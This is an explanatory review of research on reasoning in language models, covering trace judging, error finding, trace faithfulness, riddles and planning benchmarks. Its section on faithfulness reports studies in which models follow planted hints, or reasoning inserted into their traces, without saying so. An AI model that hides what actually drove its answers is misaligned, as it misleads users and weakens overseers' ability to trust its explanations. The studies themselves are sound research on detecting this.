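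Nyandwi and colleagues compared GPT-4o with three other judge models on 600 traces. Average agreement was between 83.7 and 88.8 per cent. Kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance and reaches 1 when judges always agree, ranged from 0.46 to 0.56. It was higher for expressed uncertainty (0.71 to 0.79) and well-matched confidence (0.56 to 0.81). The researchers also checked 120 traces by hand and agreed with 95.1 per cent of GPT-4o's 720 decisions about six behaviours. This is good evidence that the labels are consistent, but judges can agree because they share a bias. Relabelling the traces with the correct answers hidden would be a better test.

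An experiment with prompts comes closer to showing cause. The researchers prompted Qwen3-4B-Thinking to match its confidence to its reasoning, identify the relevant field of knowledge and recognise missing information. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 84.8 to 90.6 per cent. Prompting it to express doubt at every step lowered accuracy to 80.2 per cent. The first prompt also helped on a second mathematics benchmark but made no clear difference on hard science questions. Even on MATH-500, it is unclear which habit helped. Well-matched confidence rose by only 3.4 points, and recognition of missing information became slightly rarer. Expressed uncertainty fell by 21 points, so the gain may have come largely from less hedging.

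### Solving a problem and finding an error

A first-error test isolates verification because the model only has to find where another solver's solution goes wrong. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) gave 800 ProcessBench problems to GPT-4 and GPT-5. Each model tried to solve every problem and, separately, looked for the first error in another model's solution to it. Both models assessed solutions more accurately when they could solve the problem. On the harder of two problem sets, GPT-5 correctly assessed 70.5 per cent of solutions to problems it had solved and 24.6 per cent to problems it had not.

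The models' low scores for finding errors are probably wrong. GPT-5 solved 97.4 per cent of the school problems but located the first error in only 4.8 per cent of the faulty solutions to them. ProcessBench numbers steps from 0, and in one example GPT-4 identified the same false claim as the human expert but called it step 3 instead of step 2. If the models often counted from 1, the marking would have rejected many correct findings. This would not have affected solutions without errors, where the expected answer is −1, and GPT-5 scored 97.1 per cent on those. Earlier results also make 4.8 per cent implausible. On the same school problems, Zheng and colleagues reported a combined score for faulty and faultless solutions of 79.2 for GPT-4o and 93.2 for o1-mini. The equivalent figure for GPT-5 in the later study is 9.2.

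The link between solving and assessing is also doubtful. Nearly all the correct assessments of school problems were of faultless solutions, and models are more likely to write faultless solutions to easy problems. GPT-5 also solves easy problems more often, so difficulty alone could produce the link. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may influence both results.

ProcessBench gives better, though older, evidence that solving problems and finding errors are different skills. In late 2024 the open model QwQ-32B-Preview was approaching o1-mini at solving problems, but it averaged 71.5 at finding errors while o1-mini averaged 87.9. Even a correct step number may overstate a model's skill, as *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) found. In one case a model picked the right step in a handshake problem, then changed the answer to 22 when it should have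 been 12. The study therefore also required a valid correction. *Hard2Verify* (2025) made the task harder by using 200 frontier-model solutions to difficult open-ended problems. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps there were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

A model's written check may also do little to verify a solution. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that when the model Qwen3-8B accepted a faulty step, its written check tended to repeat the step's mistake instead of redoing the calculation. The researchers suspected that the model was already inclined to accept or reject the step before it wrote the check. They compared its internal activity just before checks that correctly rejected a faulty step and just before checks that wrongly accepted one, then added the average difference to its activity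 while it assessed new solutions. In one case the model had accepted that $(x - 16 + 100) - 25$ equals $x + 44$. With the difference added, it did the calculation and got $x + 59$.

The same change made the model more likely to reject correct solutions, so it had become stricter rather than simply more accurate. The experiment shows that the activity before a check influences the verdict, but the words of the check may sometimes matter too.

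### Whether a trace shows what led to the answer

A trace is valid if its steps correctly lead to the answer, and faithful if it shows how the model actually reached that answer. A model can recall an answer and then write a valid derivation that played no part in producing it. It can also make a mistake and record it faithfully. Cai and colleagues distinguish the written trace from the solver's actual state because a trace can reveal parts of the process without being an accurate account of it.

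Researchers can test faithfulness by planting a misleading hint in a question, such as a note that the user prefers a particular wrong answer. If the model gives that answer, they check whether it acknowledges the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight reasoning models gave the answer a hint pointed to. The working and the answer shown to the user diverged in 55.4 per cent of these cases, ranging from 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash. A reader who sees only the final explanation may therefore miss an influence that is visible in the working. In some cases, the model would have chosen the wrong answer without the hint, so not every case shows the hint's influence.

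A model may mention a hint without relying on it. *Lie to Me* (2026) therefore asked three judge models whether the hint was a reason for the answer, and told them to say no if the model mentioned the hint only to dismiss it. However, the judges saw only 4,000 characters of each trace, and traces often run to thousands of words. A model that acknowledged the hint outside that portion would have appeared not to acknowledge it.

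Researchers can also change the trace itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a made-up reason into a model's trace, for instance that it should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. The paper reports that the inserted reasoning affected the outputs but the models did not disclose it. Traces can therefore influence answers, but a model's later explanation of its answer can still be misleading.

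### Kambhampati's critique

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has made the most sustained case against treating traces as thinking. In *Position* (2025), he, Valmeekam and colleagues accept that models do better when they write intermediate text first, but deny that this makes the text a meaningful account for a human reader. Training usually rewards outcomes, and a model that has learned from human writing will produce phrases such as "aha" whether or not anything has changed inside it. Developers also train models to write readable traces. DeepSeek gave R1 extra training partly because an earlier version mixed English and Chinese in its traces.

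In the best-known experiment behind this view, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (*Beyond Semantics*, 2025) trained models with half a billion parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces recorded the steps of A*, a search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance left. Because the algorithm has exact rules, a program could check every step. Models trained on correct traces still produced invalid traces before giving correct paths. Reinforcement learning then made the paths more accurate without consistently making the traces more valid.

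The researchers also trained models on mazes paired with traces from different mazes. These models solved about as many mazes as those trained on correct traces, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. So the improvement from writing a trace need not come from what the trace means.

Puduppully and colleagues, who include Kambhampati, have since found that this result does not hold everywhere, as meaningless working gave no benefit on iGSM problems. Models trained on working from unrelated iGSM problems answered 81.7 per cent of problems correctly within the training range, but 19.9 per cent of those at its upper limit of 15 operations. Models trained with no working did slightly better, at 87.6 and 24.7 per cent.

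When the researchers scrambled roughly the first fifth of the text in each training trace, the models remained as accurate as those trained on clean traces, although none of their traces passed the check. This shows that a trace can be useful without being valid throughout, but not that meaning is irrelevant, because the rest of each trace was still readable and correct.

The study also questions whether solutions without unnecessary steps are evidence of planning. The original iGSM paper inferred planning from the fact that its models calculated only the quantities they needed. But every training question asked about the last quantity in a chain, so a model could appear to choose the necessary steps simply by working towards the end. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about other quantities, the share of correct solutions containing unnecessary steps rose from 0.4 to 3.7 per cent, and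 from 1.3 to 9.6 per cent in problems with more irrelevant information. Most of the extra steps led towards the quantity at the end of the chain. The habit of working towards the end clearly plays a part, but more than 90 per cent of the traces still contained only what was needed, so the models mostly adapted to the new question.

There are good replies to the broader critique. In all these studies, the researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial problems, so the results show what can happen rather than how often it happens in frontier models. Venhoff and colleagues found patterns of internal activity that trigger particular reasoning behaviours, and Zhou and colleagues could change a model's verdicts by altering its activity. These findings count against Kambhampati and colleagues' argument that a model has no internal state that could change at an "aha" moment. Phrases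 in a trace may therefore correspond to real changes inside a model, even if they describe those changes badly. Puduppully and colleagues themselves say that reading traces can remain useful for monitoring models, but they warn that a trace that is reliable on familiar problems may become unreliable on harder ones.

### Claims that need evidence from actions

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that Kambhampati has compared a reasoning model to someone exercising with a fitness trainer on the phone. The trainer asks for ten crunches, hears sounds of effort and then hears that the crunches are done, but cannot know whether the person did any.

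A reader can see whether a written trace includes a plan or discusses an alternative, and can check whether a step is valid by comparing it with the problem. Showing that a model tested its answer, changed its mind because of evidence or abandoned a failing approach requires a record of what it did. If an agent writes that it has tested a correction, for example, the log of its tool calls shows whether the test ran. Kambhampati and colleagues exclude tool calls and their results from their critique because these must have a meaning outside the model. Agents ignored evidence at least once in 68 per cent of 619 laboratory tasks that researchers annotated step by step. Such failures are easier to establish with a record of experimental results.

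Even a log does not show why an agent acted. Mara's database query would look the same if she had been browsing with no explanation in mind. To find out whether the result guided her, a tester could store each sale twice in the database and see whether she then corrected the till instead of the program. The same test works for a model. If it changes its next action when the evidence changes, but not when an irrelevant detail does, the evidence affected its choice, regardless of the reasons written in the trace.

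A model solving a mathematics problem without tools takes no outside actions, so a tester can alter its written working instead. The tester changes an intermediate result and lets the model continue. If the model still reaches its original answer without mentioning the change, the answer probably did not depend on that step.

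## Understanding the problem and choosing an approach

Representing a problem well can remove most of the work of solving it, as it did for the knockout tournament. In one old puzzle, the solver must decide whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. There are too many arrangements to try one by one, but a solver who thinks about colour doesn't need to try any. Each domino covers one black square and one white. Opposite corners have the same colour, so cutting them off leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, which the dominoes can't cover.

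Models sometimes find a useful way to represent a problem only after a long search. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* describes a person who solved a checkerboard problem with a short argument about the layout of the colours. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote more than 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on the same problem, listing coordinates one by one and switching between hypotheses before it reached an abstraction. *Creativity or Brute Force?*, which uses brainteasers to study models, counts a solution as creative if it reframes the problem or uses a shortcut instead of testing every possibility.

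Reframing a problem is worthwhile when designing a sales report, because the designer must first decide what the report is for, but someone adding up a day's sales should just follow the procedure. An approach that suits one kind of problem can also do harm on another. On questions about what other people believe or intend, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) links long deliberation to failure in reasoning models. Limiting the length of their reasoning helped, so the length itself contributed to the failures and wasn't just a sign of hard questions. The models also tended to start from the answer options and look for a way to justify one. They were less likely to choose wrong options when they had to reach a conclusion before matching it to an option.

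### The elements of reasoning

In the Cognitive Foundations study, Li and colleagues compared how models and people work on different kinds of problem. A revised version from November 2026 has far more human data than the original and reverses some of its findings. The researchers began with 28 elements of reasoning from the psychological literature and sorted them into four groups:

| Group | What it covers | Elements |
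|---|---|---|
| Invariants (4) | Properties of any valid reasoning | Logical coherence, compositionality, productivity, conceptual processing |
| Meta-cognitive controls (5) | Choosing and overseeing an approach | Self-awareness, context awareness, strategy selection, goal management, evaluation |
| Representations (7) | Ways of organising knowledge and steps | Sequential, hierarchical, network, ordinal, causal, temporal and spatial organisation |
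| Operations (12) | Actions that build, check or change a representation | Context alignment, knowledge alignment, verification, selective attention, adaptive detail management, decomposition and integration, representational restructuring, pattern recognition, abstraction, forward chaining, backward chaining, backtracking |

Li and colleagues illustrate the groups with a child building a LEGO spaceship. The child combines simple ideas into a new design (compositionality), decides whether to plan first or start building (strategy selection), thinks of the ship as a body with wings and a cockpit (hierarchical organisation) and takes off a wing that won't hold (backtracking). Selective attention means picking out the relevant details and ignoring the rest. Forward chaining means reasoning from known facts towards the goal. Li and colleagues call monitoring "evaluation".

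The study covers 192,212 traces from 18 models. Sixteen text models each attempted 10,597 problems, and an audio model attempted 4,660 more. The researchers count the other 18,000 traces, which are curated solutions to image problems, as the work of one model. Only 539 of the text problems were ill-structured, because the main source contained mostly questions with checkable answers.

To compare models with people, Li and colleagues wrote 30 problems that need no special knowledge: ten well-structured story problems, ten diagnosis problems and ten ill-structured case analyses. In one diagnosis problem, a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts but is attentive in person and active on social media, and the solver must work out what is happening and what to do. People recruited online talked through their thinking as they worked, producing 1,346 usable transcripts from 236 participants.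 Fifteen of the text models each attempted every problem once, giving 450 traces.

GPT-4.1 marked the passages that showed each element and scored the element 0 if it was absent from the trace, 1 if it was partly present and 2 if it was clearly present. Longer traces tend to show more elements, and the models' traces were longer, with a median of 475 words against 326 for people. The researchers therefore adjusted each score, $s$, for the number of words in the trace, $w$:

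$$s' = s \times \frac{\log 368}{\log w}$$

The median length of all the traces was 368 words, so the score of a trace that long doesn't change. In a 1,000-word trace, a score of 2 becomes 1.71.

GPT-4.1 also graded the answers as correct or incorrect by comparing them with a reference answer. Where a problem had no checkable answer, the reference came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a "correct" case analysis is one that GPT-4.1 rated at least as good as Claude's. People's spoken answers met the standard in 507 of 1,346 attempts.

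To study the order in which elements appear, Li and colleagues turned each trace into a graph. A link between two marked passages records that one follows the other, lies inside it or covers nearly the same text. They then summarised many graphs as a single path of up to seven elements. The typical path starts with the element that most often comes first and repeatedly takes the most common link to a new element. The successful path starts with the opening element most strongly associated with correct answers, then follows the links most strongly associated with correct answers. Because the procedure adds one link at a time, it can produce a path that no single trace followed in full.

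### Starting to derive too soon

Thirteen of the 16 text models made meaningful use of at least 25 of the 28 elements. The exceptions were two models with 1.5 billion parameters and DeepHermes-3, the least accurate of all the models. On the 30 shared problems, the models showed every element that people showed, and they showed 25 of the 28 more often than people did.

This overturns part of the original version, in which Li and colleagues had only 54 human transcripts and reported that people used more abstraction and conceptual processing than models. In the new data, models averaged 0.79 for abstraction and 0.99 for conceptual processing, compared with 0.49 and 0.58 for people. People still showed more self-awareness and context awareness. One participant explained that slow replies hurt because texting was how they stayed connected and reassured, whereas the model Olmo-3-7B analysed the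 friendship from the outside. Some of that difference surely arose because the question was about hurt feelings.

The models' first step mattered more than the steps they left out. On algorithmic problems, which have a fixed procedure, and on diagnosis problems, the successful path began with selective attention, while the typical path began with forward chaining. Forward chaining was the first element in 36 per cent of algorithmic traces and 45 per cent of diagnosis traces. After the first step, the two paths were similar. Tom also began in the typical way when he rewrote the rounding code before finding out which days were wrong.

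The pattern does not hold for every kind of problem. On the shared story problems, the successful paths of both people and models began with forward chaining, perhaps because story problems contain little irrelevant information. On the shared case analyses, the models' typical path included selective attention among its first three elements. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) also classes 21 per cent of the steps in reasoning models' traces as understanding, so these models do not neglect it altogether.

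It is also unclear whether selective attention causes success. Li and colleagues calculated the associations across different problems and models, so a strong model might both attend to the details first and get the answer right for some other reason. Backtracking was associated with failure on algorithmic problems, but difficulty could explain this, since solvers backtrack more on problems they find hard. When Nyandwi and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, the apparent harm from expressing uncertainty disappeared. The same comparison would be a much better test of whether starting with selective attention helps.

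### Problems without a checkable answer

People and models both used fewer elements on case analyses than on story problems, but they dropped different ones. The table shows how much each element's average score changed on the 0-to-2 scale.

| Element | Change in people | Change in models |
|---|---|---|
| Goal management | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Self-awareness | +0.12 | −0.16 |
| Evaluation | −0.08 | −0.72 |
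| Verification | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Forward chaining | −0.72 | −0.64 |
| Strategy selection | +0.52 | +0.67 |

People kept track of their goals slightly more on the open-ended problems and checked their work nearly as much. Models did much less of both. Li and colleagues suggest that models check where they can recompute an answer, as one would expect from training on problems with verifiable answers. The original version also reported that models fall back on rigid step-by-step reasoning when problems are ill-structured. The new figures don't support this, because forward chaining fell by similar amounts in people and models.

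The models' checking declined steeply, but from a high level. Across all three kinds of problem, they averaged 0.67 for verification and 0.94 for evaluation, compared with 0.41 and 0.61 for people. The decline shows that models check open-ended work much less than they check a calculation, not that they check it less than people do. It could still reduce their success on open-ended work, because in the larger set of traces, the presence of an element was on average 2.4 times as strongly associated with success on ill-structured problems as on well-structured ones.

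Failure was also harder to see in the models' traces, because a model's reasoning can be coherent and still lead to a wrong answer. People's logical coherence scores averaged 1.81 in correct attempts and 1.02 in incorrect ones, while the models' averages differed by only 0.18. People who were failing often noticed, and some said things like "I am not good at this type of problems."

A lack of checking was a better sign that a model's trace was incorrect. Verification averaged 0.79 in correct traces and 0.21 in incorrect ones, and evaluation averaged 1.06 and 0.46. However, the comparison pools all three kinds of problem, and models check least on case analyses. If they also failed most often on those, the kind of problem would explain part of the difference. The published averages also imply that the models answered about four-fifths of the problems correctly, which leaves a small sample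 of about 90 failed traces.

### Giving models a successful approach

If strong models have the right elements but start in the wrong place, telling them where to start should help. Li and colleagues took the successful path for each of 11 kinds of problem and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn it into instructions, with a goal and five concrete actions for every element. The instructions ranged from 344 words for story problems to 1,215 for dilemmas. The researchers placed these instructions before each problem and tested 15 open-weight models on 50 problems of each kind. Each model had originally solved half of its 50 problems, so the experiment could detect both new successes and new failures.

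| Models, by accuracy without guidance | All problems (points) | Well-structured (points) | Ill-structured (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest five | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 |
| Middle five | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 |
| Weakest five | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 |

The strongest group improved from 59.0 to 64.3 per cent overall. The smallest models lost most, with DeepScaleR-1.5B falling by 13.1 points. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to the difficulty of following a plan with several phases while solving the problem. The averages hide some odd results. For example, Hermes-3-Llama-3-8B, in the weakest group, gained 21.3 points on ill-structured problems but lost 22.7 on well-structured ones.

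The gain of 9.7 points depends heavily on dilemmas, where the strongest models improved by 18.8 points, compared with 8.4 on case analyses and 2.0 on design problems. Without dilemmas the average would be 5.2, slightly below the gain on well-structured problems. Grading is also least reliable for dilemmas. They have no correct answer, so GPT-4.1 compared the models' responses with one by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the instructions. Following those instructions may have made the responses more like Claude's without making them better. Human graders, or reference answers from another model, would help to test this.

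The even split between solved and failed problems also makes the gains hard to apply to ordinary use. Suppose guidance corrects 40 per cent of a model's wrong answers and spoils 20 per cent of its right ones. On an evenly split sample, accuracy rises by 10 points. But if the model normally solves 80 per cent of such problems, as Qwen3-32B did across the whole text collection, accuracy would fall by 8 points because most of its answers were already right.

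The experiment compared guidance with the bare problem, so even where guidance helped, the results don't show that the order of the elements was responsible. Instructions of the same length with the steps shuffled would make a fairer comparison. The experiment also covered only open-weight models from 2025 or earlier. The Decoder points out that proprietary models may behave differently if their developers trained them more on human reasoning.

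### Riddles without a trick

A riddle tests the choice of approach in a simpler way, because the solver has to decide whether to look for a trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, and the solver has to explain how this is possible. The usual answer is that his horse is called Sunday. If he rides out on Monday instead, the question sounds the same but there is no trick to find, because one night after Sunday is Monday.

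For *The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues wrote 30 such pairs by taking genuine riddles from the internet and changing a few words in each so that a literal answer was enough. Nine models each answered all 60 questions ten times. One hundred adults each answered three genuine riddles and three altered ones, with no time limit. The researchers accepted unexpected answers that made sense, so a model could still say the horse was called Sunday as long as it left on Monday.

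They also tested how well the models remembered the genuine riddles by giving them the first 40 per cent of each riddle's words and asking for the rest. The last column of the table shows how many riddles each model completed almost word for word.

| Solver | Genuine riddles (% correct) | Altered riddles (% correct) | Riddles recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
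| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | – |

On average, the models got 84.9 per cent of the genuine riddles right and 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. People did better on the altered ones. When models got an altered riddle wrong, they were looking for a trick 90.8 per cent of the time. Memory contributed to this. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. But remembering a riddle did not always lead to the mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and answered 86 per cent of the altered ones correctly.

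People rarely ask how something is possible unless it is puzzling, so a model might reasonably look for a trick. Fascendini and colleagues reply that even if this is a sensible guess from past riddles, the model has not judged whether the question in front of it needs one. The human results support them, because people read the same words and mostly answered literally.

Some of the people's success on the altered riddles came from a general preference for literal answers, which is also why they did badly on the genuine ones. A fairer measure of flexibility is how much a solver changes approach between the two versions. People looked for a trick in 63.3 per cent of genuine riddles and 11.6 per cent of altered ones, a difference of about 52 points. The models looked for one in 82.7 and 49.7 per cent, a difference of 33 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from about 98 to 3 per cent, so it adapted far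 better than people did.

The comparison disadvantages the models in one respect. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, and Fascendini and colleagues report that extended reasoning was off for all nine models. A model that gives its answer immediately cannot first write out what the question requires, whereas people could think for as long as they liked. However, the researchers describe switching reasoning off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models on their default settings. If Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons somewhat by default, that could explain its unusual result.

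### Whether extended reasoning would help

No one seems to have published a repeat of the riddle experiment with extended reasoning on, and results from similar tasks are mixed. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested models on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. In one, a dog crosses a river without getting its fur wet. The familiar explanation is that the river is frozen, but this version is set on a hot, rainy day, and the solver must say whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. The reasoning model o3 solved 59.7 per cent of the altered puzzles, while GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved 29.5 per cent. Of the 51 puzzles that only one of them solved, o3 solved 48. The gap is large, but the two models differ in more than extended reasoning. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers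 treated as a similar pair, the gap was only 10 points.

Reasoning may also make models more literal. "Some of the guests left" is strictly true even if all of them did, although most listeners would take it to mean that some stayed. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that thinking moved 21 of 24 models towards the strict reading of "some" or "or" when they had three answers to choose from. A more literal model should do better on altered riddles but might do worse on genuine ones. It would have a different default, rather than choosing an approach to suit each question.

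Longer reasoning can also lead a model back to a familiar problem instead of the one it was given. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives a version of Fibonacci's rabbit-breeding puzzle in which the first pair is permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning concluded that the number of rabbits never changes. The reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, decided that the pair must be only temporarily infertile and applied the usual growth pattern. The paper presents this as part of a wider tendency to override a question's stated conditions in favour of a familiar template.

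### Missing skill or unused skill

The altered riddles are the clearer case of unused skill. Models that can solve difficult mathematics problems can work out that one night after Sunday is Monday, so when they miss it, they have chosen the wrong approach. It is less certain that they can tell which approach a question needs. Researchers could test this by asking a model, before it answers, whether each question contains a trick. If it correctly identifies that a question has no trick but still gives a trick answer, it has the skill and isn't using it. If it misjudges the question, it lacks the skill of recognising the kind of problem.

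Prompts that change a model's approach give some indirect evidence of whether its errors come from the approach or from lack of ability. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), a second attempt with an added cue to reconsider raised accuracy in mathematics from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent but improved crosswords by less than half a point. The models apparently had some mathematical ability that they had not used the first time, but little unused ability in crosswords. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues explicitly told five small open models what not to do, such as make assumptions about missing information. Accuracy on the altered puzzles rose by between 4.7 and 10.1 points, but even the best model reached only 56.4 per cent. Either the prohibitions were the wrong instructions, or most of the remaining errors came from lack of ability.

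Li and colleagues conclude from the guidance experiment that capable models already have what they need to succeed but do not use it unprompted. Their results are consistent with this but do not establish it, because the instructions specified the kind of problem, the approach and the actions for each step, and so may have supplied some of the skill as well as prompting the model to use it. The gains on well-structured problems are better evidence than the larger gains on dilemmas, because the answers to well-structured problems do not depend on Claude's opinion. The smallest models more likely lack the skill, since most of them did worse even when the instructions specified the approach.

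## Planning a sequence of actions

When the answer to a problem is a series of actions, the solver must put them in an order that works, because each action changes what is possible next. A planning task has a start state, a set of actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the solver can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes.

In Blocksworld, the standard example, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks on a table. It moves one block at a time, and can put one block on another only if neither has anything on top of it. Suppose block A sits on B, B sits on C, and D stands alone, and the goal is to have A on D with B still on C. Moving A from B to D puts A on D and frees the top of B, which reaches the goal in one move.

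Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, give the usual definition of a valid plan. Let $s_0$ be the start state, $G$ the set of states that satisfy the goal, and $\gamma(s, a)$ the state that follows when the solver takes action $a$ in state $s$. If the preconditions of $a$ do not hold in $s$, then $\gamma(s, a)$ has no value. A plan $a_1, \dots, a_T$ is valid if every state in the following sequence exists and the last one satisfies the goal:

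$$s_t = \gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t) \quad \text{for } t = 1, \dots, T, \qquad s_T \in G$$

A validator is a program that checks a plan by carrying out its actions one at a time. It would reject a plan that begins by moving B, because A is on top of B. It would also reject a plan that only moves A to the table, which is allowed but leaves A in the wrong place.

A solver could also take every stack apart and rebuild it by moving A to the table, B to the table, B back onto C, and A onto D. That takes four moves when one was enough, but the validator accepts both plans. A score based on validity therefore can't distinguish a solver that checked whether B was already in place from one that didn't.

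### The claim that language models cannot plan

Early language models did badly on such tasks. In 2022, Valmeekam and colleagues published *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, and the following year they presented PlanBench, a collection of planning tasks that many later studies used. As *PDDLCoder* (2026) explains, PlanBench's prompts state the actions with their preconditions and effects, and planners and validators check the answers. Its Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and can each be solved in at most 16 steps. Even so, models' plans often looked plausible but failed validation.

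Language models failed more often at planning tasks when researchers replaced the names of the actions and objects with meaningless ones. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches for a plan systematically, because the structure of the task stays the same. A model that does worse after the renaming must have been relying partly on familiar words.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, measured this effect by renaming a growing share of the symbols in Blocksworld. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5 per cent with familiar names to 40 per cent with every symbol renamed. The model never declined to answer, so all the additional failures were malformed or impossible plans. But the researchers limited its output to 2,048 tokens, which left little room to work through a problem.

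By 2024, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues were arguing that language models cannot plan, but can help by proposing plans for an external verifier to check. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recount two findings that supported this view. Writing out their reasoning improved models' Blocksworld plans only when the prompt was narrowly tailored to the problem. Models also made their plans worse when they criticised their own work, while using a reliable external verifier improved the plans. Reasoning models then did much better, but at first they were still unreliable on larger tasks and on tasks with renamed symbols.

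### Frontier models against classical planners

The claim no longer holds for the best models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, revised May 2026) tested models on eight domains, or kinds of task, from the 2023 International Planning Competition. It used 360 newly generated tasks, 45 per domain, to reduce the risk that models had seen them in training. The tasks were much harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some plans of more than 1,000 steps.

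Each model received the task in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which states preconditions and effects in a form that programs can read. The prompt also contained two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The model had one attempt and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. A validator checked every plan. Three classical planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task. LAMA is a common baseline, and the other two had each won a track of the 2023 competition. The researchers then repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string.

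| Solver | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The GPT models improved quickly. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 20, but none when the names were random. GPT-5 solved 205, and 152 when the names were random. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably caused the jump.

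Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is small for a test with one attempt per task. In one domain it solved four more tasks with random names than with ordinary ones, presumably by chance. The result is better evidence that the model matches the competition winners than that it beats them. It was also uneven across domains:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Best classical planner | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
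|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 31 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (coordinating planetary vehicles) | 34 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes in a grid) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 |

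The models did especially well in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions. But in Rovers, the best planner solved more than twice as many tasks as any model. Picking the best of the three planners for each domain would solve 253 tasks in total, compared with 247 for picking the best model for each domain.

Random names did not completely disguise the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's traces show that it often worked out which domain it was facing from the structure alone, for instance by recognising a grid with pushable boxes as Sokoban. It did this consistently for Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never for the other four. Its performance on the recognised domains may therefore owe something to similar tasks in its training data. But recognition can't explain the whole result, because the model lost only seven tasks to random names in the four domains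 it did not recognise, the same net loss as in the four it did. (A model can also recognise a domain without writing so in its trace.)

Producing these plans took a lot of computing resources. A classical planner typically solves a task within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory just to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote out much longer reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

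### The Illusion of Thinking and the replies to it

A few months before GPT-5, an influential paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models four puzzles and made each one gradually larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. Checker Jumping requires swapping two rows of checkers. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle was Blocksworld.

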